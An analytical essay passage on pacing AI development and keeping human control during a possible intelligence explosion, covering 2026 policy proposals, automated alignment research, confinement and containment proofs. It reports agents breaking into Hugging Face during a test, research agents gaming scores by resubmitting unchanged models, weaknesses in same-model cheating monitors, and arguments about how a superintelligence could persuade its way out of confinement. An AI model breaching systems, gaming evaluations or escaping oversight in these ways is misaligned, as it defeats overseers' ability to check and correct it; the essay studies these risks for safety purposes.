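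Inspections can also make joint restraint stable in the first version of the game, where a developer who races alone scores 4. If inspectors catch more than half of all cheats, a developer whose rival is holding back can expect to score less than 3 by cheating, so it does better to hold back too.

Both developers also have to take the danger seriously. If A thinks that racing alone is worth 4 while B thinks it is worth 2.5, then without inspections A will race, and B will expect this and race too. Real developers also make many decisions over several years, so they have chances to build trust or punish cheating. This game leaves those chances out.

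### Technologies that governments tried to hold back

If competition always defeated restraint, history should contain no successful cases. It contains a few, though most of them are partial.

| Technology | What governments did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing from the air | An international conference banned it for five years in 1899 | Several great powers did not join a later renewal, and Italy dropped bombs from an aeroplane in 1911 |
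| Battleships | Five naval powers agreed in 1922 to limit their fleets | The limits mostly held until 1936, but the powers competed in cruisers instead |
| Nuclear weapons | Most countries joined a treaty of 1968 that relies on inspections | Nine countries have them, while President Kennedy had feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s |
| Biological weapons | Countries banned them in 1972 without any inspections | The Soviet Union signed and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme |
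| Human cloning | Many countries banned it after scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 | Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person |

Restraint on human cloning is weak evidence against Vinge because a country gains almost nothing by cloning people. The weapons cases are better tests, and they roughly fit the game's prediction. Anyone can count battleships and inspectors can measure uranium, and for years governments gave up something they wanted in both cases. Nobody could check for biological weapons, and one signatory to the ban cheated on an enormous scale.

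Keeping the number of nuclear powers down to nine has probably made the world much safer, but if one superintelligence is enough to cause a singularity, prevention has to work every time. History offers more evidence that a technology can be slowed down than that it can be stopped forever.

The naval treaty's limits on battleships held, so the navies put their effort into ships that the limits didn't cover. Limiting AI by a single measure could likewise shift effort to whatever that measure doesn't cover.

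### How few companies make the chips

AI also depends on a few suppliers, a weakness that many older technologies lacked. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Companies then put the chips in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. A government that wanted to know who was training the largest models would have only a few factories and very large data centres to watch, so developing a rival system in secret would be much harder than secretly growing bacteria.

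For now, this leaves a fairly short list of candidates for Vinge's "someone else". The list would grow over time because better software reduces the computing power needed for a given ability. Suppose the requirement falls by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 33,000 next year and about 400 in five years, which hundreds of companies and universities could afford. Chip controls could therefore slow the leading developers for some years, but a permanent ban would have to cover ever smaller collections of chips or restrict the research that makes software more efficient.

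### Would China take the lead?

In Washington, the competitor people have in mind is usually China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tests the common assumption that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would keep their current pace and eventually overtake them. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies so closely.

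The article compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding behind the leader. They can train on the output of American models, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and sometimes get American chips or secrets. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy.

Suppose Chinese companies are seven months behind and American companies halve their pace. If the Chinese companies kept their present pace, they would catch up in 14 months. If they could manage only three-quarters of that pace without American companies to follow, it would take 28 months, and at half the pace they would never catch up.

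Nobody knows which of these is closest, but the example shows why a slowdown uses up less of the lead than people tend to assume. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI to automate research, would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. If so, the United States could begin to slow down without waiting for an agreement with China. It could not stay slow indefinitely, and a complete halt would use up the lead fastest.

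The article also considers a rule requiring companies to wait longer before releasing finished models. This would probably preserve or even increase the American lead, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. But it would do little to slow an intelligence explosion, because companies could keep using their unreleased models for research.

### What people tried between July and September 2026

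In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter signed by 1,171 of them. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research and that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, since "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to do it now. They did not ask for a slowdown itself.

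The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Developers stuck in a prisoner's dilemma have good reason to ask an outsider to change the payoffs so that they can all slow down.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He proposed three steps:

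1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check whether it kept its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, if they could find ways to verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and had started working with such evaluators by November. The second step has a legal problem as well as a commercial one, because competitors who agree to produce less usually count as a cartel. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants governments to allow limited exceptions for cooperation on safety.

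That month, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to improve safety and security. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI later said that the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). So a leading company can pause by itself for a while, although Vinge's argument makes that seem unlikely. But OpenAI's complaint about its rivals shows why one company would struggle to sustain a long pause.

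Governments did less. On 25 September, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a continuing dialogue about superintelligence, according to Axios. Neither measure slows AI research, but the channel may stop an accident from turning into a conflict, and officials who talk regularly may eventually trust each other enough to negotiate limits.

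Four days later Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The accord itself does not change each company's incentive to race, although auditors might later supply the verification that a pacing agreement needs.

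### Proposals from a group of researchers

The most detailed set of proposals came from more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that governments have to create their powers in advance, because an explosion would move faster than normal lawmaking. They suggest that governments consider these measures:

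- **Information:** Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models improve, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Independent auditors could test models before companies use them internally.
- **Conditions for going on:** A company might need adequate safeguards or wider consultation before it continued. Governments could also limit how much ability may grow within a given period.
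- **Ways to stop:** Officials would work with data centre operators on options to pause particular AI research jobs, and would develop tools to check compliance with future agreements.
- **Isolation:** Companies would have to run some automated research on networks with no connection to the outside world.
- **Direction:** Tax incentives, prizes and access to computing power could draw effort towards safety research and useful applications, such as treatments for neglected diseases.
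- **Relations between countries:** Governments would share reports of incidents, negotiate agreements, rehearse an explosion in war games, and make clear whether and how they would deter another country from rapidly expanding automated research.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary dated 28 September, calls the limit on growth a "speed limit". Most of the proposals would give governments the option to slow AI down, but the paper doesn't argue that they should do so immediately. That made it easier for people from competing companies to sign, but it postpones the hardest decision, which is how much evidence of danger would justify slowing down.

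The paper also recognises that governments could abuse powers to slow AI development. A badly designed law might let a government slow every company except its favourite. This would be worse than ordinary favouritism because the favoured company could gain enough of a lead to impose its decisions on everyone else. Independent auditors and equal rules for all leading companies would reduce the risk, but any authority able to stop a training run could still misuse that power.

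### What would a limit measure?

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that AI companies limit the speed of AI development using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts the next piece of a text, where lower scores are better. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, companies would agree on a score that no model may go below until they can monitor and understand its behaviour to a defined standard.

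OpenAI published scores for its own models for the first time. GPT-3.5 had about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the newest models less than 0.8. (Perplexity in the textbook sense can't be lower than 1, so these figures must use a related scale.)

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, can still distinguish between models that all get full marks on an exam. But Pachocki concedes that it doesn't directly track the tasks people care about, and that reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and keep improving its models by other means, much as navies built cruisers when a treaty limited their battleships. Regulators would need to combine perplexity with direct tests of dangerous abilities, including the ability to do AI research.

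OpenAI's leaders took up the idea eight days later. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that common standards are also meant to keep careful developers from losing out to careless ones.

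The proposal is remarkable because it came from a company that had scheduled an automated AI researcher for 2028. Altman admitted it was a high-level idea and the details would matter a lot. Neither he nor Pachocki has said what the first threshold should be, and no company has accepted a binding limit.

### A waiting period between models

Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on the same day as OpenAI's statement. He rejects a halt for a reason much like Vinge's. He thinks stopping AI development is infeasible, and also undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and because the benefits are so great. But he now wants laws to govern the pace, since voluntary promises don't bind a company that refuses to make them.

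Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out Amodei's five principles for laws to slow frontier AI. The first three are risk assessments, compulsory testing and embedded evaluators. The fourth would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next leading models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Under the fifth, regulators could block the training or use of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he gives no figures for the thresholds.

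The waiting period is the most interesting of these because it directly affects the generation time. We assume that each model must be finished before it can help with the next, and that the generation time is only the training time plus any wait.

| Training time | Cycle without a wait | Cycle with a 90-day wait | How many times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 180 days | 2 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 120 days | 4 |
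| 7 days | 7 days | 97 days | about 14 |

The rule would have its greatest effect when improvement was at risk of accelerating out of control. It would also set a minimum generation time, so even if training took no time, there could be only about four rounds of improvement a year. By Ord's theorem, this minimum rules out a finite-time singularity as long as the rule applies to every improvement that matters.

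A company could get around the rule in several ways. It could improve its models in many small steps, none of them large enough to count as "much more capable". It could keep using the previous model for research while the new one was on hold. It could also describe work that made models more capable as safety research, since the two often overlap. The agency enforcing the rule would need people inside the company who understood the research, so the rule depends heavily on the embedded evaluators.

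Anthropic has begun a smaller version of the experiment. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, it now waits 14 days after training each new model before using it for research on the next model's abilities. This wait lengthens a cycle with 90 days of training by about 16 percent, but it would triple the length of a cycle with one week of training.

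The company also postponed the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. If METR was right that Anthropic was making about two years of progress in one, losing all of those six weeks would still leave it with about 1.8 years of progress over the year. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that smaller research projects continue, so the company will lose less than that. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January.

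So far this is a modest slowdown by one company. Announcing it still risked upsetting Anthropic's new shareholders, since the company had sold shares to the public only eleven days earlier and the buyers presumably did not want slower progress.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law, especially Amodei's insistence that states may pass stricter rules and that companies remain liable for harm they cause. He also agrees that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. But he objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front so that other companies will copy its safety practices. He argues that this also encourages rivals to copy its speed, and he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

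Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and says that leading by example works to some extent from second place, though less powerfully. It's hard to see how anyone could measure whether the good example outweighs the extra speed, and Anthropic has a large financial interest in believing that it does.

### Is a delay of two years worth having?

Even a successful slowdown might achieve too little. Noah Smith argued on Noahpinion, after METR's report came out, that if an intelligence explosion starts once AI reaches some threshold, slower progress will still reach it. Halving the pace would move the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He wrote that people could enjoy the extra years, but that this would be a small benefit if the result is a catastrophe.

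Only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and Smith agrees with Vinge that nobody could organise one. He is more hopeful than Vinge about a slowdown, which he thinks people could manage if they were frightened enough, but he doesn't think it would help. Once progress became explosive, AI safety research would immediately fall behind, and the machines would choose their own values.

Smith's arithmetic on the dates is correct. Halving the pace doubles the remaining time, so it delays a threshold two years away by two years and one ten years away by ten. A slowdown therefore adds more time the earlier it starts. If Smith expects the intelligence explosion around 2028, he has good reason to say a slowdown would come late, but people who expect it in the 2040s would gain much more from one.

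The main disagreement is about what anyone could do with two years. Amodei conceded in his first essay that extra time would have been nearly useless in 2023, when models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers needed to study. He thinks researchers can now learn so much from models that even an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk. He would spend the time improving security and monitoring, developing training methods that keep models safe as they become more capable, studying what happens inside them, and designing tests that they can't easily evade.

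Suppose 1,000 people work on safety and the threshold is two years away. They can do 2,000 person-years of work before it is reached, or 4,000 if everyone else halves the pace of AI progress. If the safety work takes 3,000 person-years, the slowdown gives them enough time to finish. If it takes 100,000, or if no amount of work on weaker machines would help with much stronger ones, Smith is right. Amodei's claim about a year or two is a judgement by someone who knows the research well, and he has published no estimate of how much work remains. The slowdown would also help less if AI does much of the safety research, because the researchers would have weaker AI assistants.

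Smith treats pacing as ending when the explosion begins, but Amodei's waiting period would also apply during the explosion. If getting from the threshold to superintelligence took ten generations, each with a week of training, the explosion would take 70 days. With a 90-day wait before each generation, it would take more than two and a half years. Smith could fairly ask who would enforce the wait against machines cleverer than the inspectors, though the early generations might not be that clever.

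Another of Smith's own arguments makes pacing look more useful than he suggests. He doubts that an intelligence explosion would be very different from the rapid progress already under way, which he expects to produce machines superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. He also writes that pacing might be effective if progress is steady, because safety research could then catch up. If steady progress alone will produce such machines, a slowdown could be worthwhile whether or not an explosion happens.

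## Could people stay in control while it was under way?

Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it looks circular. People would ask the machine for advice because they couldn't work out how to control it themselves, but they could trust the advice only if the machine was already on their side. Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences.

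Some answers are easier to check than to find. Someone who could never find the factors of a huge number can still check proposed factors by multiplying them together. If the machine's advice about how to control it were like that, people could use the advice without trusting the machine. Those who think control must fail argue that people would have no time to check, that the machine would be too clever to contain, or that mathematics rules out a reliable check.

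### Five generations in one review

Suppose a thorough safety review takes 30 days. When a new model arrives every 180 days, the reviewers finish long before the next one. If that interval falls to 6 days, five new models arrive during one review. If each model is 10 percent more able than the last, the newest is 61 percent more able than the one the reviewers have just finished studying. The backlog also grows. After 60 days there are ten new models, and a team that reviews them one at a time has finished two.

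One reply is to make everyone wait for the review, much as Amodei's proposed law would, so that each cycle takes 36 days instead of 6. Chalmers suggested giving the first machines a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before deciding whether to go on. He called this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and admitted that it was far from foolproof.

A developer who skips the reviews moves six times as fast as one who waits for them. The argument from speed therefore shows that people will lose control if competition stops them from waiting, but not that waiting is impossible.

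Another reply is to let machines do most of the reviewing. If they could do 25 of the 30 days' work almost instantly, and people needed five days for the rest, a review would fit inside a six-day generation. If generations shortened to four days, it would no longer fit unless people gave up some of their share too.

### Can AI systems do the safety work?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether models that help build their successors could help alignment researchers just as much. Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave a partly encouraging answer.

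Chen and colleagues set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the research literature, propose a training method, try it on a small model for about half an hour and get a score. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The researchers rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

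For all ten failures, the top method improved the model's score on a test that the agents hadn't worked towards. The methods also kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with an average of 20 percent for six human researchers.

That comparison favors the agents, because the people had up to eight hours and one attempt each, without seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so the agents could be very useful even if they were no better at the task.

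In an intelligence explosion, a weaker system would have to help align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable and had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score. Anthropic's full training closed 72 percent in the released version of Opus 4.8.

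This is probably the best evidence so far that safety work could keep up, but the two models were only two points apart on Epoch's index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent public rate. Sonnet 5 also worked directly towards the audit that produced the final score, so it may have learned to satisfy the audit better than it learned to make the model safe.

Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that agents can't work towards a score on a failure that nobody has discovered or learned to measure. They add that some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, so alignment could improve more slowly than ability, which is easier to test. More computing power would help researchers find rare failures, because they could run many copies of a model at once. It would help less with failures that are slow to appear, since one that takes three weeks to emerge would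 still take three weeks with a thousand copies running.

Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a better score by chance. None of the confirmed cheats affected the reported results. But the monitor that looked for cheating ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. These agents also weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and a future system might try harder.

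### Mistakes that nobody notices

Automated safety research could go wrong even if no agent ever cheated. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to produce the evidence that the next one is safe, with people doing less of the work each time. They fear that this could end with everyone confident that a dangerous system is safe.

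They argue that much alignment research depends on judgements that nobody can mark right or wrong, such as what an honesty test on a weak model implies about a strong one. If people train agents by rewarding work that looks correct, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that people are worst at spotting. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested, a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make.

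Separate pieces of evidence can also share a flaw. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of passing each of five safety tests. Its chance of passing all five is 1 in 100,000 if the tests are independent, but 1 in 10 if they all have the same blind spot. Agents with the same training are more likely to share blind spots than a varied group of people, so five favourable reports from them may be little stronger evidence than one.

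In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Physicists believed for decades that an aether carried light, and gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may not get a second chance, because they might discover the error only by releasing a dangerous system.

Their argument is compatible with the results of Chen and colleagues, who, partly because of this problem, chose failures that benchmarks can score. Automation already seems to speed up the measurable part of the work. Nobody has shown that it can do the rest reliably, and if it can't, people will need enough time to do that part themselves.

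### Could people confine a more intelligent machine?

A review is only useful if the machine stays confined until the reviewers have finished. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler argued that people could confine superhuman machines and safely use their results. Vinge replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked up by captors who think a million times more slowly. In the time the prisoner did a year's thinking, the captors would do about half a minute's worth, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually find a way to persuade them.

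He was equally doubtful about building rules into the machine. He argued that rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. This argument depends on competition between developers. If they all had to follow the same rules, a machine with rules would no longer be at a disadvantage.

Chalmers's ideal form of confinement was a "leakproof" singularity, in which the machines live in a simulated world and can't affect ours until people have studied them and decided they are safe. He concluded that a perfect version is impossible or pointless, because people must observe the machines to learn anything from them, and whatever people observe can influence them. A superintelligence that understood human psychology and wanted to get out would almost certainly succeed.

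However, Chalmers thought that confining the earlier, weaker machines to a simulated world could work for a while, if people avoided communicating with them and gave them as little information about humanity as possible. The computer running the simulation also limits how far the machines inside can improve, and people can slow the simulation down to give themselves time to think. Chalmers preferred slowing it down to switching it off, which he thought would be a form of genocide if the machines were conscious.

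AI companies have done nearly the opposite of what Chalmers recommended. They train their models on enormous amounts of human writing, let millions of people talk to them and give them tools for acting on the internet. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposedly isolated and nowhere near superintelligent, so confinement can fail much earlier than he hoped, if only because the isolation is poor.

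Vinge and Chalmers make a strong case that people couldn't confine a superintelligence that wanted to escape. But as the computer scientists Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter have argued, a machine's designers have an advantage over captors because they can choose its goals. A machine that wanted people to stay in charge would have no reason to defeat them, however clever it was. Confinement would then only have to protect people while they checked whether they had got the goals right.

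### A proof that nobody can check every program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that complete containment is mathematically impossible. The proof rests on the halting problem, which is the problem of predicting whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can do this correctly for every program and every input. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that ran the predictor on itself and then did the opposite, so the prediction would be wrong.

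The proof about harm then takes only a few steps:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether running a given program would harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if T stops, and causes none if T runs forever.
4. So the checker's verdict on the new program would reveal whether T stops.
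5. Turing proved that nothing can reveal this for every T, so the checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program. Guaranteeing its safety would then require a checker that works for every program.

The proof is valid, but it supports a much weaker claim than the paper's title. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that engineers need to check only particular programs, not all possible ones. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but mathematicians have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers could also design an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

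Suppose a machine may only run programs that a timer cuts off after a million steps. Every program then stops, so the halting problem doesn't arise. For any such program and input, a checker can run a copy in isolation for a million steps and see whether it reaches a forbidden instruction.

A checker could also allow only programs that it can prove safe. It would block some harmless programs, but the theorem doesn't rule out such a checker. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if the control method also lets it act whenever it would do no harm. By that definition, a method that blocks everything fails to contain the machine, even though nobody would be harmed.

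Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, but reply that a superintelligence restricted in that way could not help with problems like epidemics and poverty, which require dealing with the whole complexity of the world. This is a serious objection to relying on verification, but it concerns how much usefulness people would have to give up. Alfonseca and colleagues also accept that an approximate checker might have an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate. People already run billions of programs without any proof that they are safe.

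The proof makes control look easier than it is in one respect, because it treats harm as a single labelled instruction that a checker could recognise. Whether a real system's advice about a new drug is harmful depends on chemistry, patients and doctors, and nobody can write a complete definition of harm in code. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice even when no theorem implies it. Verifying a large neural network may be infeasible for reasons unrelated to Turing's work.

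### Yampolskiy's case against complete control

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, makes a wider argument. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, complains that researchers assume the control problem is solvable although nobody has shown it. He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when a passenger tells it to stop:

| Kind of control | What the car does |
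|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and drives to a gym, because exercise would do the passenger good |

Yampolskiy claims that none of these kinds of control can guarantee both safety and human control. His example for explicit control is the order "Disobey!", which a machine can't follow without breaking it. Under delegated control the machine makes the decisions, so people aren't in charge even if it treats them well. The kinds in between give up some safety for some control, or the reverse.

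The paradox is rather weak, because a soldier can't carry out the order "Disobey!" either, and nobody concludes from this that armies are uncontrollable. A machine that responded to a contradictory order by asking what the person meant would be safe enough. The car example gives a better reason to doubt that people could stay in control. A machine that looks after people well must sometimes interpret or refuse their orders, and each time it takes a little control away from them.

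People can accept that trade-off without losing control altogether. Yampolskiy himself says that a program for playing noughts and crosses can be fully verified, and that a more capable system might be very useful and only slightly risky. His claim is only about complete control in the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. In that case he thinks partial safety is worthless, because one failure could end humanity. But even if no design is perfectly safe, researchers would still have good reason to reduce the risk, since a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster is far better than 1 in 10.

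### Would each machine pass its goals on?

Even if people give the first machine good goals, after a few generations of machines they may not understand the work well enough to check whether the newest ones still have those goals. Chalmers warns that the values designers approve of in one machine may not survive all the way to superintelligence. In an emergency, a machine might build a powerful successor without taking the time to get its values right. If a later machine valued scientific progress but was indifferent to human life, Chalmers would not expect people to survive in the long run.

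A machine would usually have its own reason to pass its goal on to its successor. If its goal is to cure diseases, a successor with some other goal won't cure them. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Yampolskiy quotes, notes that a machine may therefore face a control problem of its own when it switches on a more powerful one. But the machine may fail to pass on its goal. Today's developers influence a model's goals through training but can't simply read them off or copy them into the next model, and a machine that used the same methods would have the same difficulty.

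Small risks also add up. Suppose each generation has a 1 percent chance of getting its successor's goals badly wrong. If each is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold rise in intelligence takes 49 generations, and the chance of at least one failure is 39 percent. One failure may be enough, since a machine with the wrong goals has no reason to correct them. But if the risk halved each time, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, 0.25 percent and so on, the total would stay below 2 percent however many generations followed. To keep the total risk low, each machine would therefore need to be better than the last at passing on its goals.

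Nobody has proved that people could not stay in control during an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky, quoted by Yampolskiy, says an impossibility proof might have to show that an AI could not rebuild itself many times while keeping the total risk knowably low. He once thought the problem so clearly solvable that he would feel relaxed given 200 years to work on it and no penalty for failure, but an explosion would allow neither.

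Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral. If he was right, more intelligent machines might correct any bad values they inherited. But David Hume thought that reason could serve any goal, good or bad. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. Even if Kant was right, people might lose control to kind machines that overruled them, though the outcome could still be good.

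Only the argument from computability proves anything impossible, and it rules out a perfect checker for every program, which people may not need. The argument from ability shows that control would be very hard once a machine was trying to escape it, so it is urgent to get the goals right first. People's chance of doing that depends on the pace. At six days a generation, the 49 generations would take less than ten months. With a 30-day review before each new one, they would take nearly five years, and if the reviewers caught nine out of ten inherited errors, the chance of a failure at some point would fall from 39 percent to about 5 percent.

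## If the outcome cannot be foreseen, can anyone prepare for it?

In 1993, Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their strangest stories millions of years ahead, but now found that their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable within decades. The strong form of this claim is that nobody alive today can say anything useful about what happens once minds greater than ours direct events. Preparing would then be pointless, because nobody would have any reason to expect a given measure to help rather than harm.

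The strong claim would also rule out confident predictions of disaster, and Vinge didn't keep to it himself. In the same essay he predicts, though vaguely, that after the singularity superhuman minds will exchange information much faster than speech allows, and that they may copy and merge parts of themselves.

### The debate of 1998

Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and an open debate followed on a mailing list for two weeks in September 1998. In his reply, Vinge noted that people usually doubted whether machines could ever match human minds. The 13 commenters mostly attacked the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

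Vinge compared people trying to understand superhumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson thought that any creature with human-level thought could understand higher minds at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. A goldfish can't understand people because, unlike them, it has no abstract ideas. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view, only an intuition.

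The programmer Hal Finney questioned the comparison between people facing superhuman minds and animals facing people (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). A butterfly understands nothing about people, but it flies away from large animals, and this simple model of us works because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches do even better. People might likewise predict the few things about superhuman minds that matter for living alongside them.

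This is a good argument against complete unpredictability, but the comparison isn't very reassuring. The instinct that protects a butterfly from a child with a net doesn't help when a farmer ploughs up the meadow. Insects' models of us fail when we do something new on a large scale, which is what people worry a superintelligence might do.

Some limits should hold however intelligent machines become. Vinge once suggested that after the singularity, any goal that people could state and measure might be attainable. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, replied with examples of clear goals that would remain unattainable, and Vinge thought they were good examples. As far as anyone knows, for instance, no mind can send a signal faster than light, so a message to the nearest star would still take more than four years.

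Economics and natural selection may also carry over. If many agents want the same limited energy and materials, they will have to trade, fight or go without. If they copy themselves, the types that copy themselves most successfully will become more common. But this reasoning depends on there being many separate agents, so it is of little use for predicting what a single superintelligence with no rivals and no need to reproduce would do. Vinge also imagined minds that join to solve a hard problem and then split up again, much as companies merge and break up, so that the losers of a competition become part of the winner. The reasoning would be hard to apply to such minds because it would be unclear how many agents there were.

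By the end, Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence may well arrive if technical progress continues, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He still felt drawn to the stronger version of his claim, but found the milder one more and more plausible. A superhuman mind might even have a conscious part no deeper than a person's, supported by extraordinarily good intuition.

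Hanson wrote in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* that this mostly satisfied him, but he questioned the speed of the change. Most people would accept that our descendants in a billion years might be hard to imagine, but Vinge expected a change that large within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson objected that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become much faster over the last century without speeding up progress much. Finney replied that computers might still have been doing too little of the world's thinking to make a difference.

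The speed of change matters a great deal for planning. If the world becomes strange over a century, people can revise their plans as they learn, but if it happens within a year, they will have to rely mostly on what they prepared beforehand.

### Predicting who will win

Yudkowsky argues that people can sometimes predict where a smarter mind will end up even when they cannot predict how it will get there. For example, a spectator could expect Deep Blue to win without foreseeing its moves.

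Suppose a spectator has a 50% chance of guessing each move a chess program makes. The chance of guessing 40 in a row is about one in a trillion. But if the program's rating is 1,200 points above its opponent's, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that it will win. To predict the win, the spectator only needs to know that the program is trying to win and is much better than its opponent. Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge applies to predicting the moves, so it doesn't rule out this kind of forecast.

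If engineers knew that a superintelligence's goal was to eliminate malaria, they could reasonably expect malaria to disappear, even if they couldn't guess the method. The same reasoning supports some gloomy forecasts. If a machine far more capable than people had a goal that required taking control from them, people should expect to lose control, even if no one could describe in detail how it would happen.

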